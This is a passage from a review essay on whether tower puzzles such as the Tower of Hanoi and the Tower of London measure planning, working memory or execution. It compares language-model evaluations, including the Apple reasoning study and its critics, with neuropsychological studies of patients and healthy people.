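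*From Proof to Program* (2025) supports Apple's suspicion of right answers that come from tools. Access to a code interpreter raised models' final accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points. But their reasoning, which final accuracy doesn't measure, became shallower, and it lost coherence as they called the tool more often.

The agentic-gap argument is much stronger for code than for tools in general. Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without their thinking modes, solve the Tower of Hanoi through an interface that moved one disk at a time, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Their performance collapsed on smaller towers than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often repeated moves in loops. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact tower sizes at which performance collapsed are uncertain. The interface probably didn't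 help because the models still had to choose every move, whereas a program written by the model computes the moves.

### What each side takes the puzzle to measure

Shojaee and colleagues say that the Tower of Hanoi tests several abilities at once: breaking a problem into subproblems, keeping track of the disks, obeying the rules while planning ahead, and putting the steps in the right order. We can't tell from a score of zero which of these a model failed at. Giving the models the algorithm should have spared them most of the work of finding subproblems and ordering steps. It didn't help, so the models probably failed at tracking the disks or executing the procedure accurately. Khan and colleagues draw nearly the same conclusion from the same result. They disagree with Shojaee and colleagues mainly about whether such a failure is a failure to reason.

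A ban on tools makes sense when a test measures whether a model can carry out a procedure unaided, because a code interpreter would carry it out for the model. A program is better evidence of whether a model can find a solution, but only if the model could not have remembered the program, which rules out the Tower of Hanoi. Khan and colleagues propose testing models both with and without tools. That would help as long as researchers treat the two scores as measures of different abilities and do not just prefer the higher one.

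The critics' case is weakest on the short puzzles. Opus and Lawsen estimate that River Crossing with five pairs takes about 20 moves, so o4-mini did not fail for lack of room to write the answer. The ban on tools made the search harder, but it does not explain why the model claimed that no solution existed instead of saying that it had not found one. That false claim also weakens a point in the original comment, which credits models with "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", because a model that calls solvable puzzles impossible may be right about the unsolvable ones only by accident.

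## The view that tower puzzles never isolated planning

Apple's researchers and their critics disagree about why the models failed, but both mostly assume that a tower task given under fair conditions would measure reasoning or planning. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, have argued for decades about whether it does even in people. Some think a person can do badly on a well-run tower test without having any particular problem with planning.

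### Shallice's patients

The case that tower tasks measure planning began with Shallice. He theorized that people can carry out routine actions more or less automatically but need a higher-level control system for anything new, so brain damage could impair non-routine performance and leave routine performance alone. To test this, he used ideas from artificial intelligence to design the Tower of London, a task meant to depend heavily on planning. Patients with damage to the left front of the brain had a specific deficit on it. After some further tests, Shallice concluded in 1982 that these patients had a planning impairment.

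A general mental decline would lower scores on almost any test. If patients do badly on the Tower of London but normally on other tests, the problem probably lies in something that only the Tower of London requires. Planning is the obvious candidate, but a new puzzle also requires the solver to hold back tempting moves and remember where the balls would be after each move.

### Errors at goal-subgoal conflicts

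In *Are the Frontal Lobes Implicated in Planning Functions?* (1995), Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman gave five-disk Tower of Hanoi problems to healthy controls and to 20 patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The patients did worse than the controls but used the same general strategy, and they made their errors where a goal conflicted with a subgoal.

Someone who could not plan at all would probably make mistakes throughout the puzzle, or use a cruder method than other people. Patients who use the usual method but make mistakes at one kind of move seem to have a narrower problem. Goel and Grafman therefore thought it was a mistake to interpret the low scores as a planning deficit.

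A position with three disks shows what such a conflict involves. Suppose disks 1 and 2 are already on C, the goal peg, and disk 3, the largest, is alone on A. Two of the three disks look finished. But disk 3 can't go to C while anything is on it, so the solver has to move both finished disks to B. The goal is to have disks 1 and 2 on C, and the subgoal is to get them off it. The shortest solution is:

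| Move | Disks on C afterwards |
|---|---|
| Disk 1 from C to A | 1 |
| Disk 2 from C to B | 0 |
| Disk 1 from A to B | 0 |
| Disk 3 from A to C | 1 |
| Disk 1 from B to A | 1 |
| Disk 2 from B to C | 2 |
| Disk 1 from A to C | 3 |

That is seven moves, the same as from the start with all three disks on A. If disks 1 and 2 were on B instead, no disk would be on C, but the solution would take only four moves because disk 3 could go straight to C. A solver who judges progress by counting the disks on the goal peg will therefore rank the two positions in the wrong order. The first position has three legal moves. Two take disk 1 off C, and the third moves disk 3 from A to B, which keeps the count at two but leaves the solution still seven moves away.

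Morris, Miotto and colleagues (1997) tested the idea directly in *The Effect of Goal-Subgoal Conflict on Planning Ability* by separating problems with such a conflict from problems without one. They compared patients with frontal-lobe lesions, patients with temporal-lobe lesions, and controls. The patients with left frontal lesions had trouble with the conflict problems. This supports Goel and Grafman on where the difficulty arises, but only for damage on the left side. It doesn't explain why conflicts are hard for these patients.

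One possible explanation comes from a computer model. Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016), in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, had a program solve three-disk problems by choosing intermediate positions to aim for. Its "look-ahead" setting favours positions that many short routes pass through, while its "perceptual" setting favours positions that look like the goal. The researchers gave the look-ahead setting 85 per cent of the weight to imitate healthy controls, and gave the perceptual setting 85 per cent to imitate the patients.

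They then ran both versions on one three-move problem and two seven-move problems, the second with more conflicts. Both versions did worse on the longer problems, but the drop was steeper for the simulated patients, as it had been for Goel and Grafman's real patients. Donnarumma and colleagues add that random noise in a good strategy would not produce this pattern. However, because they chose the 85 per cent figure themselves, the simulation shows only that a preference for goal-like positions could have caused the patients' errors.

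### Task impurity

Psychologists use the term executive functions for mental control processes such as planning, holding back a response and switching between tasks. They work by directing other processes, such as perception and memory, and a test can detect them only through what those other processes produce. A low score can therefore come from a fault in the control process or in anything it controls, which is called the task-impurity problem. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) cites the psychologists Paul Burgess and Louise Phillips for this problem. It also cites Phillips and Patrick Rabbitt for a related complaint, that researchers have not properly established the construct validity of popular executive tests, including the Tower of Hanoi.

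According to Miyake and colleagues, many of these tests had met only the loose standard that at least some patients with frontal damage found them hard. But some frontal patients have no trouble with such tests, and some patients with damage elsewhere do very badly. A person's second score on the same tower may also reflect a different mix of abilities from the first, because executive control seems to matter most when a task is new, and people may change strategy between sessions or even within one.

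Miyake and colleagues tried to work around the impurity by giving 137 students several simple tasks for each of three executive functions: shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibition (holding back a dominant response). Each task mainly required one function. They then used statistics to extract what the tasks for each function had in common, so that the peculiarities of any single task mattered less. Of the three functions, inhibition had the strongest relation to Tower of Hanoi performance.

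This fits Goel and Grafman's finding, because at a conflict the solver has to hold back the move that looks like progress. But Miyake and colleagues left planning out of their three functions, partly because they thought it harder to define precisely. Their study therefore could not have found a link between the tower and planning, and it did not measure how much planning the tower requires. Planning and inhibition may not even be separate mechanisms. Both terms describe what a task demands of a solver, and a single mechanism could conceivably meet both demands.

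### The case for tower tasks as planning tests

A defender of tower tasks can reply that conflicts are where a solver needs to plan. In the position above, the only reason to move disk 1 off C is to let disk 3 move there three moves later. A solver can see the reason for that first move only by working out its consequences, which is planning. If most other moves in the puzzle are easy, we should expect a poor planner's errors to be concentrated at conflicts.

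A recent study of the Tower of London gives this reply some support. In *No Plan, Yet Human*, Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026) used AICON, a robot-control program that never looks ahead. At each step, AICON picks the move with the largest expected reduction in the difference from the goal. It can also work indirectly, by removing a bead that blocks another or freeing a space that another bead needs. They ranked 24 problems by how many extra moves AICON took, and separately by how many positions a breadth-first search had to visit.

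They compared both rankings with how hard the problems were for four groups: 155 healthy people, 51 with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. The search matched the order of difficulty for healthy people at least as well as AICON did, but AICON matched it better for the patients, most clearly those with Parkinson's disease.

If healthy people look ahead on the Tower of London and patients mostly react to what is in front of them, the test detects a loss of planning. AICON was least reliable on the hardest problems, which involve conflicting subgoals. Migacev and colleagues suggest that these are the ones that need deliberate planning. Goel and Grafman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of error.

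There are several reasons for caution. AICON's advantage was statistically significant for Parkinson's disease and stroke but not for mild cognitive impairment, and all the human data came from one dataset. Breadth-first search is a poor stand-in for a human planner. Migacev and colleagues cite earlier work in which it fitted healthy people badly, while programs that varied how far they looked ahead fitted them best. A more realistic planner might also have matched the patients. AICON's ranking also partly agreed with the healthy group's, so people may solve some of these problems with little or no planning.

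A tower task might also miss planning problems that matter in daily life. Shallice and Burgess's *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes three patients with frontal lobe damage. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two did well on various tests of frontal lobe function. Yet all three had severe difficulty dividing 15 to 30 minutes among several simple, open-ended tasks, typically because they spent too long on one of them. In *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions* (1997), Goel, Grafman and colleagues responded to similar doubts about standard test batteries by giving patients a financial planning task.

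### Language models as patients

AI researchers have sometimes adopted the clinical use of tower tasks without considering the doubts raised in the clinical literature. Vazquez (2023), in *Artificial Neuropsychology*, asked whether language models were developing executive functions, and gave the three-disk Tower of Hanoi to two versions of GPT-3.5 and to GPT-4. All of them found the shortest solution, as did five experienced programmers. Vazquez used the time a model took to generate its answer as a measure of planning, and the number of different disk-and-peg combinations in the answer as a measure of working memory. Both measures assume the interpretation of the task that neuropsychologists dispute. The second measure seems especially doubtful, since an answer copied from memory would contain the same combinations as one worked out from scratch.

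Because the models had almost certainly seen the puzzle in training, Vazquez also wrote a disguised version, in which a crane moves three water-filtering platforms between holes in the ground. The programmers scored 0.94 out of 1 for the efficiency of their solutions, and GPT-4 scored 0.61. When the prompt included a warning that this was not the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4's score fell to zero.

These models are now very old, and the disguised puzzle changed the rules as well as the story. A platform breaks the one below only if it weighs more than twice as much, so the medium platform can safely rest on the smallest. The shortest solution takes five moves instead of seven and has no goal-subgoal conflict, because it never removes a platform from the hole where it must end up. The new version also adds a long story and a trade-off between clean water and energy. GPT-4's lower score could come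 from the unfamiliar rule, the extra reading, the competing aims or a tendency to reproduce the Hanoi solution. The test was designed to remove a different confound, but it still has the task-impurity problem.

Some AI researchers question the task. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (2020) says that the Tower of London or Hanoi is "not a proper planning task" because it can be solved without search. The standard Tower of Hanoi can be, but this is less clear for the Tower of London, where each problem has its own start and goal.

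### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists state the worry about low scores more generally. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers who study infants and animals have long faced the same issue, because limited memory or motor control can prevent their subjects from showing what they know.

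Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this idea on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar judgments, measuring each ability with more and less demanding methods. The more demanding method produced lower scores in all four areas. The gap was widest for smaller models and those trained on less data, so the same test can be a fairer measure of one model than of another.

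Their approach suggests a way to look for hidden demands in a tower task, which is to keep the puzzle the same, make everything else easier and see whether the score rises. Su and colleagues took a step toward this by building a move-by-move interface, but their models did worse with it. That counts against the idea that the models could plan well but had trouble writing out long lists of moves. However, the models were not using their thinking modes, and a long series of exchanges adds its own demands.

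Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf discuss a similar dispute in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). One group of researchers took a drop in models' scores on analogy problems as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the problems also required counting, which is trivial for people but not always for a language model. The long-corridor puzzles in "SokoBench" raised the same difficulty.

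Millière and Rathkopf also argue that people and models should face similar extra demands when researchers compare them. In many studies, people get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. Migacev and colleagues used Tower of London data from a test with four practice problems, whereas Apple's prompts contained one small worked example.

The distinction should make us equally careful about high scores. "Language Models as Models of Language" notes that a model can do well on a test through shallow shortcuts, so success doesn't establish competence either. Anyone who says a test hides a model's ability should be able to name the obstacle and show that removing it raises the score. Otherwise, no failure could count as evidence against the ability.

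### How far the comparison with patients goes

Task impurity is a problem with tests, so it applies to language models as much as to people. But the reasons for a low score will differ. A patient may have trouble judging positions by eye, while a model may lose track of a list of 200 moves.

Goel and Grafman's conclusion about patients is harder to apply to language models. A lesion study compares patients with people who are similar except for the damage, and a language model has no healthy counterpart. The closest comparison in the Apple study is between a model with its thinking turned on and off, but turning it off removes a whole stretch of working rather than one identifiable function. Inhibition is also only an analogy here. A person holds back a response they are inclined to make, while a language model has to produce a less likely token instead of a likely one, and nobody has shown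 that the two processes have anything important in common.

The models' successes also suggest that conflicts alone did not cause their failures. The shortest solution to a five-disk tower takes a disk off the goal peg eight times in 31 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. It may have followed a learned procedure without having to judge which moves looked like progress. If so, the moves that patients find difficult would have been no harder for it than the others.

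In the eight-disk puzzle, which Claude almost always failed, 81 of the 255 moves take a disk off the goal peg. No published study seems to have checked whether language models make more errors on these moves than on others. If their errors are random slips, a little under a third should fall on them. A much higher share would resemble the pattern in Goel and Grafman's patients, but it would not show whether the model had failed to look ahead or had worked out the right move and then written a more familiar one.

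## Does a long answer fail because it is long?

If Claude's errors on tall towers are random slips, the length of the answer alone might explain the collapse. Critics who blame length have claimed either that the complete list of moves did not fit within the output budget, or that it did fit but even a careful model will slip somewhere in hundreds of moves. Simple arithmetic shows that the list did fit at the sizes where the models collapsed. The claim about slips explains some of the results well and others badly.

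### Did the answers fit?

In Apple's format, a move looks like "[3, 0, 2]", which means that disk 3 goes from peg 0 to peg 2. Lawsen checked this with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and put the cost at about 10 tokens a move. A complete solution for N disks therefore takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
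|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

The budget also had to cover the model's thinking, in which the prompt asked for every move of each candidate solution. With eight disks, a model could have written out the whole solution two dozen times while thinking and still had room for the answer. With 12 disks, the answer would leave about 23,000 tokens for thinking, too few for one full draft, so space may have been a constraint. With 13 disks, a correct answer would exceed the budget, and the towers that Apple later dropped are the ones whose solutions do not fit.

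The first version of the comment by Opus and Lawsen used a mistaken formula of about 5 × (2^N)^2 tokens, which gives much higher counts than the table, with 20,480 for six disks and 81,920 for seven. The second version concedes the mistake, uses the token counts in the table, and suggests that the models chose to stop, so it now explains the failures by effort rather than lack of space.

### How small errors add up

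The claim about slips rests on the formula introduced earlier, p^T, where p is the chance of getting one move right and T is the number of moves. The formula assumes that one move's outcome has no effect on the next and that the model never corrects a mistake. Lawsen applies it to tokens instead of moves. A ten-disk tower needs an answer of about 10,000 tokens. If the model is 99.99 per cent accurate on each token, an answer of that length is entirely correct 37 per cent of the time, but at 99.9 per cent accuracy this falls to less than 0.005 per cent. He does not endorse the argument, because it assumes that a model can't recognize its own limits and adapt to them.

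Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task a model can complete. The longest task is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where s is the desired success rate. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model's success rate falls below 50 per cent after 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent after 693. To solve half of five-disk towers, a model needs to get 97.8 per cent of moves right, compared with 99.73 per cent for eight disks and 99.93 per cent for ten.

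Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so under this formula it roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 80 per cent of towers at one size should solve 64 per cent at the next, then 41, 17 and 3 per cent. We can check this pattern against Apple's results.

DeepSeek-R1 passes the check, because the same error rate per move could explain its failure at nine disks. It solved 18.2 per cent of its eight-disk towers, which corresponds to an error on about one move in 150. The formula then gives it a 3.3 per cent chance of solving a nine-disk tower, and a model with that chance would fail all 25 attempts more than 40 per cent of the time.

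A constant error rate per move is harder to fit to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. The model almost never solved the eight-disk puzzle. Even if it had succeeded 5 per cent of the time, a constant error rate would imply about 70 per cent success at five disks, where it was nearly perfect. Claude must have made more errors per move with eight disks than with five.

The formula does even worse when we compare puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies it to Apple's four puzzles with a 5 per cent error rate per step. Predicted success falls most slowly in Blocks World, where it is about 60 per cent for ten blocks (the model in the study managed 75), and fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. However, the models Apple tested did far better on long Hanoi solutions than on short solutions to other puzzles. At R1's Hanoi error rate, a model should solve about 93 per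 cent of 11-move River Crossing puzzles and 85 per cent of 24-move Checker Jumping puzzles, but reasoning models' accuracy mostly collapsed at those sizes. Length alone can't explain this, so the models must have been much worse at choosing the next move in some puzzles than in others. That difference could reflect a weakness in planning.

### Where the first error falls

The formula also implies that the chance of the first mistake coming at move t is p^(t − 1) × (1 − p). This chance doesn't depend on N, so a model with a constant error rate should make its first mistake at about the same point however tall the tower is.

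Shojaee and colleagues recorded the first failed move in each incorrect answer. For eight disks, their appendix puts it at about move 40 in one passage, the figure mentioned earlier, and at about move 50 in another. Claude's first error came at about move 100 with ten disks, but could come before move 50 with 12. They take this earlier failure as a sign that the models apply a strategy inconsistently, since a solver with a sound procedure shouldn't fail sooner on a taller tower.

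Some of this variation could come from looking only at failed answers. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error on each move makes its first error at move 100 on average if the list is very long. But a five-disk solution has only 31 moves, so the first error in a failed run must fall within those 31, and on average it comes at about move 15. The average is about 79 for eight disks and 100 for ten. The model therefore seems to improve as the tower grows, even though its error rate is the same, because a longer list leaves room for later errors.

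This effect could account for part of the rise between eight and ten disks, but not for earlier failures at 12, where the list is so long that nearly every run fails and the limit on late errors no longer matters. However, the drop at 12 disks is suggestive at best. The appendix reports only that models "sometimes" fail before move 50 at that size, first errors naturally vary widely, and 25 attempts per size leave a lot of uncertainty.

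The first 31 moves of an eight-disk solution are the complete five-disk solution with two pegs swapped. Claude almost always got those moves right when they were the whole puzzle. If its errors in the eight-disk puzzle were spread out as the formula implies, with an average around move 45, then about half of its answers went wrong within those 31 moves. Claude therefore seems to have been much less reliable on the same moves when they began a bigger puzzle, and the number of moves it had already written can't explain the difference.

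The simulator checks whether each move is legal, so it would miss a legal move in the wrong direction and record an error only when that move led to an illegal one. Some of Claude's real mistakes may therefore have come earlier than the recorded ones.

### The temperature test

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, while at 1.0, the setting in Apple's main tests, it sometimes takes a less probable one. Over a long answer, even rare bad draws would add up. To test whether these draws caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 again at temperature zero.

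R1 still collapsed on every puzzle. It failed completely at eight disks instead of nine on the Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that random sampling is not the main cause of the collapse and even helps delay it.

The first half of that conclusion seems right, but the second is weak. At temperature zero, a model gives essentially the same answer to the same prompt, and Apple's Tower of Hanoi test has one starting position for each number of disks. Many attempts at eight disks therefore amount to one. If R1 has an 18.2 per cent chance of success, that one attempt will fail about four times in five, so we should expect a score of zero.

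The test also does little to rule out the accumulation of errors. A model that always picks the most probable token can still choose wrongly at one move in 150, perhaps because it has lost track of which disk is on top. The formula depends only on the rate of wrong moves, whether they come from random sampling or from the model's own probabilities.

### Do errors breed more errors?

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Research on agents, language models that carry out long tasks through many separate actions, suggests that errors often depend on each other. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of that research, calls the formula "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can still succeed after a mistake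 if it recovers, and that dependence between errors can make the true success rate much higher or lower than p^T.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on agent tasks of increasing length, and its results include success rates both below and above what the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. From that, the formula predicts 33 per cent on tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2 per cent. The study attributes the shortfall to agents that persist in a mistake once they have made it. But the average for all ten models fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones, while the formula predicts about 34 per cent from that short-task average. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1 per cent of short tasks and 25 per cent of the longest. An accumulation of errors can't explain failures that early.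 The longest tasks seem to have been harder from the beginning, much as the eight-disk tower was for Claude.

To find out why long answers fail, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model can fail only in execution.

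Nearly all of the models tested, which came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and answered without thinking, were close to perfect on the first turn. But the accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. If a model were 99 per cent accurate on every turn, its chance of making no errors would take 69 turns to fall to about 50 per cent. Instead, accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

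To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers. When the record contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Every model, including the largest, did worse at turn 100 as the researchers inserted more wrong answers into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

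Self-conditioning could explain why an agent rarely recovers after making an error, but it is a poor explanation of the Apple results. Apple's most informative measure is the first error in an answer, which no earlier error in that answer could have caused, although wrong candidates in the model's thinking might have. Sinha and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

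Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. With a required accuracy of 80 per cent, the leading models of September 2025 reached these lengths:

| Model | Additions in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
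| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The gap between GPT-5 and the other models makes it hard to treat the length at which any one model fails as a limit of language models in general. But adding numbers differs from moving disks. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so a model could in principle do many of them in parallel, while each disk move depends on the position left by the previous one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

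They also apply their result to the Apple study. They argue that the models must have known the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, and that the failure was therefore one of execution. That inference is doubtful because the opening of an eight-disk solution is a complete five-disk solution, so a model that had learned only the solutions to short towers could also get through 31 correct moves. A good start doesn't show whether the model had a general procedure and later made a mistake in carrying it out, or had no general procedure at all.

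### Asking for fewer moves at a time

A more direct test keeps the puzzle the same and changes how much the model has to write. *A model of errors in transformers* did this with a ten-disk tower by asking for different numbers of opening moves. Accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, following the curve that the paper's error model predicted. The puzzle was always the same size, so a change in its overall difficulty can't have caused the fall. The same curve fitted a different problem, choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours, even though the prompt contained detailed instructions for solving it. This is good evidence that length by itself lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the error rate would be the same on a tower of a different height.

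Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the whole tower a fixed number of moves at a time. They started each new request from the position the model had reached, and stopped when it finished the tower or made a mistake. They tested towers of three to ten disks, ten times each. Although every answer was short, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

This confirms that the output limit was not the obstacle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also attribute the failures to the puzzle's structural complexity, but their experiment can't distinguish that from accumulated mistakes. An eight-disk tower needs 255 correct moves whether the model writes them in one answer or in twenty. Dividing the list gives the model more room but doesn't reduce the number of chances to go wrong. Zero successes in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of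 up to about 26 per cent.

Their other experiment is harder to explain by slips alone. Two copies of Gemini took turns, each working out the current position from the moves its partner had just made. The pair began to struggle with only four disks, which take 15 moves. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal. A careless solver would eventually break a rule, so this looks more like the agents had lost track of how to reach the goal.

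*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divided the task as far as possible, into single moves. The paper's system, MAKER, solved a 20-disk tower in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not generate reasoning before it answers. Each call to the model returned one move and the resulting position. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the familiar rule of cycling the smallest disk on every other turn.

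MAKER then corrected errors by voting. It kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k),

where k is the required lead. With one error in every thousand moves and no voting, the chance of a perfect million-move run is effectively zero. With a lead of three, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

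Voting works this well only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake, and usually it didn't. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. MAKER also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, the model followed the right rule but mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top.

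Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate on single moves and found that it hardly changed as they added disks. When a model is given the rule and the position, the next move is no harder to get right in a 20-disk puzzle than in a small one. Claude's results suggest the opposite for writing out a whole solution, since the same 31 moves became less reliable inside a taller tower. The extra difficulty therefore seems to come from something that MAKER handled for the model, such as finding the procedure, tracking its progress or updating the position.

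Comparing the three Hanoi experiments narrows down the cause a little. Apple supplied an algorithm but asked for the whole solution at once, and the models did no better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues divided the work but supplied no algorithm, and Gemini still failed at eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues did both, and their system completed a million-move solution. Voting was essential at that length but would have mattered much less for eight disks, since a model that errs once in a thousand moves would solve about 77 per cent of those towers without it. The type of algorithm may matter too. Apple's was recursive, so a model following it has to keep track of unfinished subproblems, while MAKER's rule requires only the last move and the current position. These comparisons are only suggestive because they involve different models. A proper test would use one model and change one factor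 at a time. *LEAD* (2026) comes close. In its experiments on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the prompt always includes the strategy, and the model either works through many steps in one context or sees each step in isolation. The model writes down both its move and the resulting position, so the researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a badly updated position.

MAKER's success is no evidence that GPT-4.1-mini can plan, because Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy that needs no looking ahead. They say they did so to test execution rather than insight. Their result does refute the idea that a language model's errors must ruin any sufficiently long task, but a program outside the model divided the task, stored the position and counted the votes.

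Execution matters, but poor planning can also cause long tasks to fail. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces long-task failures in fully predictable environments to short-sighted choices near the start. Agents that judged one step at a time left the correct path early and seldom returned to it. When the researchers added an explicit search through later consequences, the agents stayed on the path much longer and recovered more often. A simple count of failures would look much the same whether the cause was short-sighted planning or slips in execution, because both appear as wrong moves and the chance of making at least one grows with the length of the task.

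### Moves and complexity in people

Length is less of a confound in the tests psychologists give to people. A typical Tower of London problem takes only a handful of moves, and someone who made a careless error on 1 per cent of moves would still make five moves without an error 95 per cent of the time. But problems that take more moves usually demand more planning, so researchers still need to separate the effort of making moves from the effort of planning them.

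Dagher, Owen and colleagues (1999), in *Mapping the network for planning*, tried to do this by measuring blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography. Six healthy people solved Tower of London problems on a touch screen at five levels of complexity, defined by the number of moves required, and also rested. Each person had 12 scans. The researchers first looked for areas more active during the task than at rest, then for areas whose activity increased with complexity.

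Visual areas and areas that control and sequence arm movements were active during the task, but their activity did not increase with complexity. Activity did increase in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, the lateral premotor cortex, the anterior cingulate and the right caudate. Dagher and colleagues propose that these areas form a network for planning movements, which works with the areas that handle vision and carry out the movements.

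In people, then, harder tower problems seem to require more of something besides moving the balls. That may not be planning in the narrow sense, since solutions with more moves are also harder to remember. Six people is also a very small group, and *Dagher's* division is less clean than it first appears. *Analyzing Complex Problem Solving by Dynamic Brain Networks* found that the brain networks people use to plan a Tower of London solution overlap with those they use to carry it out. Carrying out a plan includes recalling its steps and checking that each one is correct, so a person who makes a wrong fourth move may have planned badly or forgotten a good plan.

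## Is the puzzle a test of working memory?

Forgetting can ruin a tower solution as easily as poor planning can, and both produce the same wrong moves. If scores depend mostly on how much a solver can keep in mind, a tower task is mainly a memory test. Psychologists have tested this by comparing people's tower scores with their memory scores, and by changing how much a solver has to remember. Researchers have also tried to reduce how much language models have to remember, although models store information very differently from people.

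### What a solver has to remember

A person solving the Tower of Hanoi needs to know the rules, the current position and the unfinished subgoals. The pegs show the current position, so someone who moves the disks while working out the solution doesn't have to remember it. But someone who plans three or four moves ahead has to remember the position those moves would lead to, because the pegs still show the starting arrangement.

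To move eight disks from A to C, the solver has to get disk 8 to C, which first requires getting disk 7 to B, which first requires getting disk 6 to C, and so on down to disk 1. The solver therefore has eight unfinished goals before making the first move, and every extra disk adds one more. At some height, the goals could exceed the solver's memory, even if the solver never made a careless mistake.

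However, anyone who can see the pegs can work out the stack again before each move instead of remembering it. They go through the disks from the largest down, starting with C as the target. If a disk is already on its target peg, the next smaller disk has the same target. If it isn't, the next smaller disk has to go to the third peg, out of the way. They then move the smallest disk that is not on its target. This takes some effort, but the solver only has to keep one disk and one target in mind at a time.

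### Do people with better memories score higher?

Welsh and Huizinga (2005) note that researchers have said the Tower of Hanoi measures planning, working memory and inhibition, but still disagree about which processes it requires.

Miyake and colleagues linked the Tower of Hanoi most strongly to inhibition. They also gave their 137 students operation span, a standard memory test in which people remember items while checking sums, and linked it most strongly to updating the contents of working memory. If the tower were simply another memory test, it should also have been most strongly related to updating.

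Memory seems to matter more in the Tower of London. Gilhooly, Wynn and colleagues (2002), in *Visuospatial and verbal working memory in the five disc Tower of London*, had 60 adults solve 20 problems and counted their total moves. They also tested the participants' verbal memory, visual and spatial memory, speed, and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). A factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together, found three factors: visuospatial working memory, verbal working memory, and a mixture of age and speed. Tower performance was related only to the visuospatial factor. Gilhooly and colleagues conclude that people choose their next goal by actively rehearsing positions in spatial memory.

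Zook and colleagues (2004) found almost the reverse in 85 students. Working memory, inhibition and fluid intelligence all predicted Tower of Hanoi scores, but only fluid intelligence predicted Tower of London scores. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because working memory and fluid intelligence are correlated, so a link between the Tower of London and intelligence could partly reflect memory.

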